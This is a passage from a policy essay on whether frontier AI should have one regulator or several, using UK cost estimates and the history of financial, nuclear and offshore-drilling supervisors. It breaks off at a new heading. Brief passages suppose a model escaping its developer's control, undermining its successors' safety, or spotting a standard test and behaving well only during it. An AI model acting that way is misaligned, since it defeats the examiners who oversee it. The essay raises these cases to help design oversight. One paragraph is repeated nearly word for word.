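The central regulator comes out more than twenty times worse than the government's preferred option, the middle one. But 88% of its costs are compliance costs, which come from the law DSIT gave it to enforce. DSIT puts the cost to a business of bringing one high-risk AI system into line with the EU's draft rules at £36,981. For the two options without new legal duties, DSIT simply assumed that the cost would be a tenth of that and that fewer businesses would act. Existing regulators enforcing the EU's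 rules would presumably impose much the same costs as a new one, so the comparison is mostly between a strict law and a mild one.

Setting up and running the central regulator accounts for only about 5% of that option's costs. DSIT also did not estimate the monetary value of the harm each option would prevent, though it expected the central regulator to bring consumers the greatest benefits.

DSIT counted 61 regulators with some responsibility for AI, assumed they had 300 staff each on average, and assumed that AI would increase their staff by 0.2% or 0.3%. That is less than one extra person per regulator, which may be enough to read guidance but not to test a model. If each regulator hired five specialists, the total of 305 would exceed the whole staff of the central regulator. DSIT assumed only small economies of scale, with a central unit of 50 people saving the 61 regulators about 18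 staff in total. The unit would therefore cost more in staff than it saved, so its value would have to come from its other work, such as monitoring risks across the economy.

Frontier Economics, the consultancy that did research for the government, made very different assumptions in *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023). It assumed that the same 61 regulators had 500 staff each and would grow by 1.5%, adding 458 people in total. A central regulator would have 500 staff and cost £38 million to set up. At about £100,000 a year per employee, the two arrangements would cost the government nearly the same over ten years, with the central one slightly more expensive.

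For the study's much larger headline figure, Frontier Economics estimated that a central regulator could cost Britain £3 billion more in lost AI revenue between 2023 and 2032 than changes to sector regulation would. Most of the revenue loss in its model comes from banning products. It assumed that sector regulators would ban fewer products, judge each in its context, and let companies assess themselves after release. The central regulator was assumed to require an outside assessment before release. Frontier Economics also assumed that the sector rules would do more for consumers' trust. Where published evidence was lacking, it relied on interviews with seven AI businesses, a workshop with seven firms, and conversations with one regulator and two AI experts.

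Either a sector regulator or a central one could enforce wide or narrow bans, so the £3 billion figure is weak evidence about how many regulators to have. Frontier Economics found almost no difference in running costs between the two arrangements. Both studies also cover thousands of ordinary AI businesses, whereas the American plans concern a handful of frontier developers. Examining five companies is a much smaller task than regulating every firm that sells or builds AI.

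### Gaps, overlaps and lenient regulators

The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024) argues that a central regulator would cut duplicated work, address risks that existing agencies don't cover, and lead the government's efforts. DSIT found gaps and duplication in Britain, where at least 18 legal frameworks bear on AI. Some regulators lacked the skills or staff to deal with AI, and businesses complained about uncoordinated reporting duties.

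A merger, however, moves the boundaries between agencies without abolishing them. An AI regulator and a medicines regulator would still have to settle which of them deals with software that miscalculates a dose. Pellerin and colleagues reviewed the mergers in Britain, Germany, Japan and Australia and found that each country still had a complex system of several bodies. Overlap can be useful, since a second examiner may find what the first missed. Gaps are more serious, because people may not notice one until something goes wrong.

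Firms may also look for the mildest regulator when agencies differ in strictness and firms have some choice between them. If an agency loses fees or influence when firms leave, it has a reason to be lenient. American banks have some of this choice because they can switch between state and national charters. A single regulator would remove the choice and, with it, this reason for leniency.

The argument is weaker against ordinary sector regulation, because a hospital cannot choose to be regulated by the banking agency. It is stronger against plans in which several bodies offer the same service, such as the FRONTIER Act's competing verifiers or the Cato Institute's specialised evaluators. Even with a single national agency, laboratories could still move work abroad. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on controlling the pace of frontier AI, warns that a laboratory facing a halt to years of work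 could restructure or move the work to another jurisdiction.

The simplest of these arguments is that a single agency is easier to hold accountable. When several agencies share a duty, each can blame the others for a failure, so legislators and voters should prefer one agency that has to answer for it. If Tern's faulty update harmed patients, for example, Congress would know which agency to question. But if that agency had examined the developer and decided to do nothing, its explanation would be the only inside account. A second agency with its own access could contradict it. Several agencies can also be held accountable if the law specifies which one must find problems and which one must act on them.

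### Risks that belong to no sector

Sector regulators have power over the firms that use AI in their fields, but some of the worst risks may arise before any such firm is involved, when no sector regulator has a reason to inspect the developer. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, expects the most serious future risks to arise inside the developers, which may use their newest models for AI research before releasing them. Such a model could escape the company's control, undermine the safety of its successors, or be stolen. The Center for AI Policy makes a similar case and adds that people could misuse one model in many fields at once.

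A frontier model could escape its developer's control, undermine the safety of its successors, or be stolen. The Center for AI Policy makes a similar case and adds that people could misuse one model in many fields at once.

MacCarthy replies that AI is already subject to many laws. Rules on fraud, discrimination and product liability apply whether or not AI is involved, and in 2023 the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan, said that "there is no AI exception to the laws on the books". Agencies can also influence developers by regulating their customers. New York City forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias, so developers who want to sell such tools there have to make ones that can pass.

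That works for a product with one purpose. It would have little effect on a developer that could lose every employer in New York as a customer without much harm to its business, and it would do nothing about a model that has no customers yet. MacCarthy leaves open whether general-purpose AI needs its own agency, but he argues that a regulator for social media, search engines and online marketplaces should not take on the job.

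People who accept the argument still disagree about timing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that Britain may eventually need a regulator for safety problems that are specific to frontier AI and cut across sectors. It reports a debate over whether to create one soon or wait for better standards and science, perhaps giving ministers interim powers. The drawback of waiting is that a government learns more slowly while nobody has the right to inspect the companies.

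This argument is probably the best reason for a new agency, and sector regulators have no good answer to it. It justifies a regulator for frontier developers, but not taking hospital software away from the people who regulate hospitals.

### Wills's case for supervisors

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills treats supervision as a last resort. He also requires that the goal matter more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and that supervision be able to achieve it. He thinks the case of frontier AI developers meets all three conditions.

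Wills reasons that detailed rules for AI would soon be out of date, and that many of the gravest risks are still speculative, so strict rules now might prevent useful work for no benefit. The companies also know more about their systems than the government does. Wills points out that supervisors already cope with this problem in aviation, nuclear power and medicines.

A legislature would begin by forbidding certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors would then collect regular reports on each developer's tests and safety measures. At first they might mostly spread good practice among developers, though in an extreme case they could revoke a licence.

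Suppose a supervisor learns at a routine meeting that an unreleased version of Tern has begun writing the training code for its successor. No rule covers this, and no customer could have reported it. The supervisor can ask who checks the code, read the records, and insist on a pause if nobody is checking it.

It is much less certain that supervision would succeed. Wills accepts that the agency would have to compete with industry for experts, and hopes that public service and real decision-making power would make up for lower pay. *Who Can Say No?* adds that bank supervision works within one country's borders, while frontier AI crosses them. The LessWrong essay concedes that AI lacks the agreed measures of risk that banking and nuclear power have, but argues that this strengthens the case for flexible supervisors over fixed rules. The lack of agreed measures also makes supervisors' judgement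 harder to check, whereas a bank that disagrees with its examiner can at least point to a capital figure they both use.

Wills's argument is about the kind of oversight and would apply to one agency or several. His concern about expertise favours putting the supervisors together, but he suggests keeping some of them apart because he is also concerned about capture.

### Knowledge, conflicting goals and mission creep

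The usual argument for sector regulators is that an AI system's danger depends on where people use it, and existing agencies know those settings best. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that Britain's sector-led approach could produce rules suited to each context. MacCarthy gives the example of pricing software. Deciding whether several shops' use of it amounts to price fixing takes more knowledge of competition law than of machine learning.

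Pellerin and colleagues describe how a merger can cut a central bank off from such knowledge. A central bank lends to sound banks that have run short of cash, and has to tell them apart from insolvent ones. Daily contact with the banks helps it do this, but in many countries that merged their regulators, the central bank ended up outside the new agency and lost that contact. A hospital regulator that left all AI examinations to another agency might similarly lack the knowledge it needed on the night it had to decide whether hospitals should switch Tern off.

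Still, sector regulators' knowledge of AI is uneven. DSIT found that British financial regulators were already working on AI while other regulators lacked the skills to begin. Even an agency that knows hospitals thoroughly may be unable to tell whether a wrong dose came from the hospital's records or from a change in the model.

Another argument for several agencies is that a single agency with two conflicting goals will sometimes have to sacrifice one of them, and may do so out of public view. Twin peaks regulation gives goals to separate agencies for this reason, and a 2008 US Treasury plan that Pellerin and colleagues describe would have gone further, with separate supervisors for soundness, consumer protection and market stability. In AI, such a conflict could arise if an examiner found a way round Tern's safeguards. Officials concerned with security would want to keep it secret until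 the developer had fixed it, while officials concerned with patients would want to warn hospitals at once. If both groups worked in one agency, its director would decide, and the public might never learn of the conflict.

But somebody has to choose, and two agencies with equal powers could give the developer contradictory orders while the flaw remained unfixed. Separate agencies seem better suited to recurring conflicts that leave time for argument. In an emergency, having a single decision-maker is probably worth the loss of openness.

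Wills also worries about mission creep, the gradual addition of duties to an agency until it neglects its original purpose. Legislators find it easier to add a task to an existing agency than to create a new one, and each task takes up staff time. The LessWrong essay predicts that an AI supervisor would end up handling complaints about privacy and discrimination. It proposes making sure these complaints have somewhere else to go, though it describes this as "easier said than done".

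Jonas Schuett and colleagues, in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), would confine close oversight to companies that develop frontier systems and treat the vast majority of AI systems more lightly. This limits how many companies an agency has to watch, but not how many subjects it has to cover. Keeping the sector regulators helps, since they already deal with most of those subjects. But they can also suffer from mission creep, because AI is an extra duty for a banking or medicines agency. DSIT allowed for less than one new person at each regulator, which suggests that such duties can be given few staff.

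### Several examiners and the same tests

Several examiners may also catch more hazards than one would, because people with different training and duties look in different places. In an invented example, a developer's systems contain 1,000 hazards, and a single well-staffed examiner misses 20% of them, or 200. Three weaker examiners would each miss half. If they work independently, so that a hazard missed by one is no more likely to be missed by the others, the first leaves 500 hazards undetected, the second reduces these to 250, and the third to 125. Together they miss 12.5%, fewer than the single strong examiner.

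The advantage is fragile. If each of the three misses 60%, they jointly miss 21.6%, slightly more than the strong examiner does. The two arrangements perform equally when the weaker examiners each miss about 58.5%. Splitting a small group of specialists into three could easily push each examiner's miss rate above that level.

Independence matters even more. Suppose all three examiners rely on the same tests, which don't reveal 300 of the 1,000 hazards. Each examiner also independently misses 200 of the other 700, so each still misses half of the total when working alone. But together they now miss those 300 and about 16 others.

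| Invented case | Hazards missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One strong examiner who misses 20% | 200 |
| Three independent examiners who each miss 50% | 125 |
| Three independent examiners who each miss 60% | 216 |
| Three who each miss 50%, with 300 hazards hidden from their shared tests | 316 |
| Three who each miss the same 50% | 500 |

In the last case two of the examiners add nothing. The benefit can also disappear in less extreme cases. With examiners who each miss 50%, about 135 hidden hazards are enough to make the three no better than the strong one.

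Frontier AI makes agencies more likely to miss the same problems. Those short of specialists will tend to borrow the same public benchmarks or the developer's own tests. Another difficulty, described in *Who Can Say No?*, is that an AI system may be able to read a check and plan around it. A model that recognises a standard test and behaves well during it would mislead every examiner who used that test.

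The case for several examiners is therefore largely a case for several kinds of test. A single agency could get some of this variety by keeping two teams that don't see each other's methods. More examiners also raise more false alarms. If each of three independent examiners wrongly objects to 10% of harmless features, a developer will face at least one mistaken objection to about 27% of them. The example also counts a hazard as found when any one examiner finds it, but the finding is only useful if that examiner can act on it or persuade somebody who can.

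### Who has to win over whom

Regulatory capture originally meant that a regulator used its powers to protect established firms from competition. People now use the term for any drift towards serving the industry over the public. The LessWrong essay distinguishes material capture, in which officials go easy on firms that might later hire them, from cultural capture, in which they come to share the firms' outlook after years of working alongside impressive people. Supervision is especially vulnerable to capture because supervisors have wide discretion and do much of their work in secret.

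Wills, quoted in the essay, lists several defences against capture. Supervisors would move to a different company at least every five years, work away from its offices, and wait several years before taking a job with a firm they had supervised. They would do more horizontal examinations, which look at one issue across several companies. The agency would hire people with different views and appoint a devil's advocate, and outside organisations would review its work. Wills also suggests making several overlapping agencies responsible for supervision, because a company would find it harder to capture all of them consistently.

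Whether overlap helps depends on whether each agency can stop a release on its own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has a 30% chance of winning over any one agency. If there are three independent agencies and any of them can stop a release, the developer must win over all three, so its chance of success is 2.7%. If all three must agree to stop a release, the developer needs to win over only one, and that chance rises to about 66%, more than twice what it would be with a single agency.

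The agencies are also unlikely to be fully independent. The essay counts only three to six American companies at the frontier, so staff leaving any of the three agencies would go to the same few employers. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a forum post that favours an industry-funded body, argues that capture threatens every arrangement, including the present one, and that industry money would at least let the body pay market wages. Higher pay makes a later job in industry less tempting, but the money would come from the companies being examined.

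A single regulator can adopt most of Wills's defences, such as rotating its staff, imposing a waiting period and comparing companies with one another. Overlapping agencies would have to divide the same scarce specialists, and if they shared tests to avoid this, they would all miss whatever those tests miss. Outside review would provide some overlap with fewer specialists. A small second body could read the main agency's findings, rerun a few examinations with its own tests, and publish its disagreement when the agency had been too lenient.

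## What mergers and splits of regulators have shown

Governments have merged and divided financial regulators often enough to test some of these arguments. In the early 1980s almost no country had a single agency checking the soundness of banks, insurers and securities firms, but by the end of 2004 there were 29 such agencies. Other countries combined supervision of only two of the three sectors or made smaller changes. *Reforming financial supervision and the role of central banks* (Masciandaro and Quintyn, 2009) found that supervisory arrangements had become more varied than ever. Economists can therefore compare countries, and inquiries into a few major failures give some idea of what went on inside the agencies.

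### The IMF's comparison of supervisors

In *Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?*, published in 2006, International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Čihák and Podpiera made the first broad comparison. They examined whether countries with an integrated supervisor, meaning one agency for the soundness of all three kinds of firm, had better supervision and needed fewer staff to carry it out. They counted twin peaks countries such as Australia as integrated, so their results don't help in choosing between a consolidated regulator and twin peaks.

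They measured quality using grades that assessors, mostly from the IMF and World Bank, had given each country for complying with international standards of supervision. The banking standard has 30 items if the parts of its first principle count separately. A country gets 4 points for an item if it complies fully and 1 if it doesn't comply at all, so its total lies between 30 and 120.

Of the 65 countries in the banking sample, 12 had an integrated supervisor. Those 12 scored about 14 points higher on average, but they were also richer, and rich countries tend to comply better. Adjusting for the general quality of a country's regulation reduced the gap to 8 points, and adjusting for income per person reduced it to less than 5. With so few countries, a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

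Only 36 countries had grades for insurance and securities as well as banking. For these, Čihák and Podpiera averaged the grades within four areas of supervision and again adjusted for income. The table gives the estimated advantage of an integrated supervisor, in points on the 1-to-4 scale. Each statistically significant result is marked with its significance level, and 5% is a stricter test than 10%.

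| Area of supervision | Banking | Insurance | Securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator's aims, independence and powers | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Rules on capital, risk and management | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.42 (10%) |
| Inspection, licensing and enforcement | 0.13 | 0.36 (5%) | 0.14 |
| Consumer protection and financial crime | 0.06 | 0.42 (10%) | 0.34 (10%) |

Banking supervision was not measurably better in countries with an integrated supervisor. Insurance and securities supervision was better in four of the eight comparisons, but three of those four results pass only the looser statistical test. If integration made no difference, about one of the twelve results would still pass that test by chance, so four is encouraging but not conclusive.

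The quality of supervision also varied less between sectors under an integrated supervisor. Čihák and Podpiera measured this variation by dividing the standard deviation of a country's three sector scores by their average. For example, a country that scores 4 for banking, 3 for insurance and 2 for securities has a variation of 0.33. Variation was about 0.04 lower overall under integrated supervisors, and the typical figure in the sample was 0.15 or less. Mergers could have had this effect by weakening good banking supervisors, but there is no sign of that in the banking scores.

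Mergers have not clearly produced the staff savings their supporters expect. In a comparison of 58 countries, adjusted for population and income, countries with an integrated supervisor had about 108 fewer professional supervisors than those with separate agencies, but the margin of error ranges from 350 fewer to 135 more. Between 1996 and 2003, staff numbers grew on average by 16% in the 14 countries that merged their agencies between 1998 and 2002, and by 23% across all 61 countries with figures, a difference well within the normal variation between countries.

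Čihák and Podpiera suggest several reasons. Savings may take years to appear, or may come from support staff, whom the figures leave out. Some merged agencies took on new duties. The three sectors may also have little work in common, since an expert on bank loans cannot simply switch to estimating an insurer's future claims. This last reason applies less to agencies testing the same AI model, so the IMF figures are only weak evidence against savings from a shared AI testing team.

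The study also cannot show that integration caused the better grades, as Čihák and Podpiera acknowledge. Capable officials may make it easier for a government both to merge its agencies and to satisfy an assessor, and a government that merges agencies after a crisis may be improving many other things at the same time. More data would help only a little, because there are only so many countries and few of them reorganise in any given year.

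Good grades don't guarantee safe banks either. Podpiera had earlier found that countries with better grades had fewer bad loans, but countries with integrated supervisors did not seem to have fewer banking crises. Britain, Ireland and Iceland were all on the 2004 list of countries with integrated supervisors, and their large banks needed rescue or collapsed in 2008. The United States, which had one of the most divided systems in the world, also had a severe crisis. Researchers could not yet grade AI supervisors this way, because governments have not agreed what a competent supervisor of frontier developers should do.

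### Central and local supervisors in Europe

The euro area allows a different comparison, between supervisors who are close to a bank and those further away. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the area's most significant banks, and national authorities supervise the rest. *The architecture of supervision* (Ampudia, Beck and colleagues, 2019) reviews the research on how the two kinds of supervisor behave.

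A paper published by the European Central Bank (ECB) concludes that central supervisors are usually less lenient than local ones. A central supervisor can compare a bank with its peers in other countries and notice risks across the whole banking system. Banks also find it harder to seek out a lenient authority when everyone uses the same rules and data. However, local supervisors tend to know more about a bank's organisation, products and markets, and the ECB still depends heavily on their expertise. The paper's favourable view of centralisation calls for some caution, since the ECB is itself the central supervisor.

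For AI, the loss of local knowledge would matter in hospitals but hardly at Tern's developer, which their regulator may never have visited.

A bank close to the threshold between national and ECB supervision may change its behaviour to stay on the side it prefers, so Ampudia and colleagues suggest taking its business model into account as well. The FRONTIER Act has similar thresholds, which could easily cause the same problem. A developer that had spent $9.8 billion on AI over three years could avoid hiring an outside verifier by postponing its next purchase of computers until its three-year total fell.

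The researchers also argue that placing bank supervision inside a central bank can shield supervisors from political pressure and capture. Their data from many countries show no sign that this arrangement goes with more instability, though they call the evidence only suggestive. In the IMF study, the quality of integrated supervision was much the same inside and outside central banks. An AI examiner in an ordinary government department would have less protection than one in a central bank, which often has its own income and a long tradition of independence.

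### Britain's Financial Services Authority

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) is probably the best-known consolidated regulator, partly because it failed so publicly. It took over the work of nine self-regulatory organisations in a merger that began in 1997. The merger was relatively quick, but the FSA still reported to two boards for about two years, according to Pellerin and colleagues, and it received its full powers only in 2001. It shared responsibility for financial stability with the Treasury and the Bank of England under what officials called the tripartite arrangements.

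Northern Rock was Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender. It had grown quickly through short-term borrowing from other banks and investors, and relied much less on savers' deposits than its rivals did. In August 2007 it could no longer borrow this way. In September, when the bank needed emergency support from the Bank of England, savers queued to withdraw their money in the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The government nationalised it in February 2008.

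The FSA's internal auditors reviewed how it had supervised Northern Rock between January 2005 and August 2007. Moore (2008), in *The blame game*, reports that supervisors held eight regular meetings with the bank in that time, none in 2005 and only one in 2006. Five took place on a single day and two were telephone calls. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings each between January and August 2007. Northern Rock was also the only firm in the FSA's "high impact" group without a programme for reducing its risks.

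The FSA had more than 2,000 staff, but only three worked permanently on Northern Rock, according to Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock*. About 18 months before the rescue, an FSA panel decided the bank deserved the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between the bank's major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. Supervisors didn't have to give such panels any developed financial analysis, so the panel could easily have missed how unusual the bank's funding was. A US embassy cable, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, also cites high staff turnover as a problem.

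The merger made one of these mistakes possible. A specialist banking agency could also have neglected Northern Rock, but it would have had no insurance department to give the bank to. Until June 2006, a department that mainly supervised insurers was responsible for Northern Rock. The bank then went to a team whose only other major company was an insurance group, and it joined similar lenders only in February 2007. Over the whole period, three heads of department were responsible for it.

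But most of the auditors' criticisms concern attention and staffing. The FSA, though merged, met the largest banks often, and unmerged regulators can also neglect a bank, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank suggested in 2023. The FSA's first remedies were more staff and better training, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, and the FSA's chief executive said it was impossible to judge whether better supervision would have changed the outcome.

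The Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* (2008) put the blame first on Northern Rock's directors, for following a reckless business model, but also said that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty. It criticised all three authorities for preparing the rescue badly and for having no clear leader. The National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* adds that in 2004 the three had identified gaps in their ability to handle a failing institution, but had not made closing them a priority. Britain's single supervisor for the bank therefore failed, and so did the arrangement that split crisis management among three authorities.

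The committee nevertheless advised against dismantling the tripartite arrangements. It wanted to give a single authority new powers over failing banks and to keep that authority separate from the FSA, so that there would be some "creative tension" between regulators. This resembles the case for a second AI body that can challenge the main agency's findings. The committee saw no conflict between having several regulators and putting one of them in charge of an emergency.

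Later evidence suggested that the problem went beyond one neglected lender. In its 2011 report on the failure of the much larger Royal Bank of Scotland, the Financial Services Authority acknowledged flaws in how it supervised banks in general. By then the government had decided to break the agency up. In April 2013 a new authority within the Bank of England began supervising the soundness of banks and insurers, and a separate agency began regulating the conduct of financial firms. Britain has not had a comparable banking crisis since, but its banks have also had to hold much more capital, so it is hard to credit the split with the improvement.

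An agency with five AI developers to watch could hardly forget one of them, but it might well neglect a sixth. Northern Rock was growing fast on an unusual business model, yet it was not among the banks that the FSA watched most closely. The AI equivalent could be a company below the revenue threshold that has found a much cheaper way to train a model as capable as Tern.

### A merger and a failed insurer in Australia

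Australia adopted twin peaks in 1998, after an inquiry chaired by the businessman Stan Wallis. It created the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) to check the soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds. HIH, one of the country's largest insurers, collapsed in March 2001, less than three years after APRA opened.

John Palmer, a former head of Canada's financial regulator, reviewed APRA's work the following year. According to Čihák and Podpiera's summary of his review, people who left the old agencies during the merger took knowledge of the industry and its history with them. Their replacements had less experience, and APRA asked them to supervise more than one kind of company while they were still learning. Some staff, old and new, were not well enough qualified. Palmer concluded that these problems had made supervision worse in the short term, but he expected many of the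 merger's benefits to come later.

A royal commission blamed the collapse mostly on HIH, which had not set aside enough money to pay future claims. It criticised APRA for missing warnings and acting slowly, but did not find that APRA had caused the failure. The case is therefore good evidence that a merger can weaken supervision for a few years, but not that the twin peaks design, which Australia kept, is a bad one.

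APRA had started without a phase-in period. Čihák and Podpiera recommend moving quickly once a government has decided on a merger, and delays can drive staff away, but HIH is a reason to be careful about how soon experienced supervisors stop supervising the companies they know. It would help if the old teams kept supervising the same companies for the first year or two while the rest of the agency reorganised.

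Mergers also have more ordinary costs. Pellerin and colleagues list new pay scales, computer systems, manuals and management structures, retraining for staff, and the cost to companies of adapting. Čihák and Podpiera add a political risk. A merger needs new legislation, which gives companies a chance to reopen arguments they lost years ago over existing rules. For instance, companies could use a bill creating an AI agency to weaken a medicines regulator's powers over diagnostic software. A simple law that left the old rules alone would reduce this risk but also leave many of the inconsistencies that the merger was meant to remove.

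Most proposals for a frontier AI agency would avoid the larger problems of a merger because they don't merge any large regulators. The main danger would be in moving the few specialists whom governments already employ. Suppose a government transfers a testing team of 40 people to a new agency in another city and ten resign. Ten resignations would have mattered little at the FSA, but here they would remove a quarter of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Čihák and Podpiera expect the most promising staff to be the most likely to leave, and AI developers would probably be glad to hire them. American supervisors of savings institutions lost many of their staff when their office moved to Dallas in 1983.

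A government could instead give the new powers to the body where the specialists already work. Pellerin and colleagues discuss this option for finance, where the obvious candidate is often the central bank. They point out that central banks usually know little about insurance or securities. An AI testing institute, by contrast, would understand the models but might never have enforced a rule.

### Germany and Japan

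Germany merged its banking, insurance and securities agencies into a single regulator, BaFin, in 2002, but left much of the examination of banks to the central bank, the Bundesbank. The Bundesbank had wanted to be the only bank supervisor, and the state governments didn't support it, but parliament still wanted to use the Bundesbank's experienced staff. Under the compromise, BaFin writes the rules and decides what banks must do, while the Bundesbank examines the banks and reads their reports. The Banking Act requires the two to cooperate, and a written agreement divides the work between them.

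This is a useful precedent for separating AI examiners from the officials who act on their findings, because the German examiners stayed where they were. But Pellerin and colleagues don't judge whether the German arrangement works well. A finding about a bank's capital may also be easier to pass on than a suspicion that a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

In Japan, the main issue was the power of the Ministry of Finance, which had been responsible for most financial regulation until the government began moving the work to a new agency in 1998. The agency took its later form only after several more reforms over two years. According to a 2003 IMF study that Pellerin and colleagues cite, the ministry still influenced regulation, and the agency had no formal channel for exchanging information with the Bank of Japan and no board to separate it from politics. A new AI agency could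 have the same trouble if the department it came from kept control of its budget or senior appointments.

Agencies that have never merged can also fail to share what they know. In 1999 the American regulator of national banks at first refused to let the federal deposit insurer join its examination of a West Virginia bank, First National Bank of Keystone. It eventually agreed, but the bank later failed. According to Pellerin and colleagues, an agency might keep a problem to itself until it grows because a rival that should have found the problem would then look incompetent, and legislators may take powers away from the rival.

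If several agencies oversaw the handful of AI developers, they would compete for credit and try to shift blame over the same few examinations. A merger would probably reduce this rivalry, though departments within one agency can be rivals too. It would be cheaper to give each agency a legal right to the others' findings, so that none could gain by withholding them.

### Agencies that promoted the industries they policed

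Two American agencies were split up for a different reason. Each was supposed to promote an industry and also keep it safe, and promoting an industry gives a regulator a direct reason to go easy on it. A financial regulator may have to choose between a bank's soundness and its customers' interests, but both are forms of protection.

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage commercial nuclear power as well as regulate its safety. By the early 1970s critics thought the commission was putting promotion ahead of safety. At hearings on reactors' emergency cooling systems, some of the commission's own experts expressed doubts that the systems would work as intended. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission. It gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

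Congress had removed the legal conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it, but much of the new regulator's staff came from the old one. Four years after the new regulator opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived, and that the regulator's organisation, staff and attitudes left it unable to ensure an acceptable level of safety.

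Supporters of nuclear power have long made the opposite complaint about the split, that a regulator with no responsibility for the industry's benefits will be too strict. In 2024 Congress told the agency to avoid limiting those benefits unnecessarily. Pellerin and colleagues describe a similar incentive in finance, where regulators are blamed when a bank fails but get little credit when a risky new product succeeds. An AI regulator concerned only with safety would probably face this complaint within a few years, especially if it delayed a model that doctors wanted to use.

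The Minerals Management Service had a financial conflict of interest as well. It leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and inspected the companies' rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. A month later the Interior Department announced that it would split the agency into three, for leasing, safety and revenue.

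The presidential commission on the spill concluded that the pursuit of revenue had compromised safety. But it also found that the agency lacked money, training and technical expertise. A review within the Interior Department counted about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf. Inspectors in one district office had accepted gifts from oil companies. Separating the inspectors from the people who collected revenue dealt with the conflict of interest, but the inspection service still needed more staff, better training and stricter rules on gifts.

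Both cases are evidence against placing AI examiners in an agency that also promotes the industry. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would work in the Commerce Department, which helps American companies sell their products abroad. In Britain, the department that houses the AI Security Institute is also responsible for growing the AI industry. Neither department depends on AI developers for revenue the way the Minerals Management Service depended on oil companies, but a minister who has promised growth may still not want to hear that the country's leading developer should delay a release.

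A separate agency would give the examiners some distance from that minister. It would help less if the pressure came from the president or prime minister, because a country that sees AI as a race with its rivals may want its whole government to promote the industry.

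## What natural experiments show about examiners

Mergers change too many things at once to show what the examiners themselves contribute. American banking offers cleaner evidence. Several times, a scheduling rule, a map drawn in 1913 or an office move has changed who examined a bank, or how closely, for reasons that had little to do with the bank. Economists call such events natural experiments, because they resemble a medical trial in which an accident decided who got the drug.

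Simple comparisons between heavily and lightly examined banks are misleading because regulators spend the most time on the banks that worry them. Heavily examined banks therefore tend to look worse, much as people who see a doctor every week tend to be sicker than others.

### State and federal examiners at the same bank

Many American banks hold a charter from a state instead of the federal government. Each of these banks has two supervisors, the state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A 1994 law meant to reduce regulatory burden led the two to alternate examinations, so a state team examines the bank one time and a federal team examines it 12 or 18 months later.

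In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used these turns to compare the examiners, looking at how a bank's grade changed when the other team arrived. Their data were examination results from 1996 to 2010. Both teams apply the same rules and use the same scale, from 1 (best) to 5. Because the turns follow the calendar, neither team should find banks in worse shape on average, and a bank cannot choose the more lenient team for its bad years.

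Federal examiners were much stricter. The table shows the share of all grade changes that they made. If the two teams had the same standards, every figure would be close to 50%.

| Banks | Downgrades by federal examiners | Upgrades by federal examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve and state take turns | 73% | 35% |
| FDIC and state take turns | 60% | 46% |
| All | 62% | 45% |

The difference was widest in the grade for management, which probably leaves examiners the most room for judgement. State examiners also tended to undo federal examiners' grade changes. Typically, a federal examination lowered the grades of about 7 more banks in every 100 than it raised, and the state examination that followed raised about 5 more than it lowered.

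Agarwal and his co-authors thought it unlikely that state and federal examiners made a good team because of their different standards. They considered whether the state examiner might do a quick check before the federal examiner's full one, or whether banks might tell a lenient state examiner what they would hide from a stricter federal one. But state examiners reversed federal examiners' judgments, which someone doing a preliminary check wouldn't do. They also became more lenient, relative to federal examiners, when the local economy was doing badly, which is when a thorough examination is most useful.

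The leniency seems to have been harmful. States with a wider gap between the two sets of grades had more bank failures, more banks unable to repay government bailout money after the 2008 crisis, and larger losses when the FDIC sold off failed banks' assets. An individual bank with a wider gap was also more likely to fail later. Without this record of failures, nobody could say whether the federal examiners were right or just harsh.

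The most important factor in the states' greater leniency was local unemployment, which suggests that state examiners were reluctant to be strict with a bank whose borrowers were already struggling. A shortage of money and qualified staff also contributed.

The study is evidence against having two agencies take turns examining the same AI developer, but not against having two agencies. Before the 1994 law, banks faced state and federal oversight at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient once the agencies began alternating, because the tougher examiner was absent half the time. Two agencies that examined Tern's developer together, or that each kept the right to examine it every year, would avoid this problem but need more examiners.

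The banking evidence suggests that examiners tend to go easy on a firm when their own government needs it to do well. In AI, the federal government could have that need as easily as a state, so the more lenient examiner could be the federal one.

While a federal agency was in charge, the banks in the study also held more capital, reported more bad loans and made less profit, though their lending grew just as fast. The effects were small. The banks had average assets of roughly $95 million to $160 million in 1996, and all were healthy, since only those with a grade of 1 or 2 could join the scheme. But some of the changes began before the federal team arrived. If the banks made them because they knew when the stricter examiners were due, an AI developer with a published examination date would probably prepare in the same way.

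### Two supervisors for almost 500 lenders

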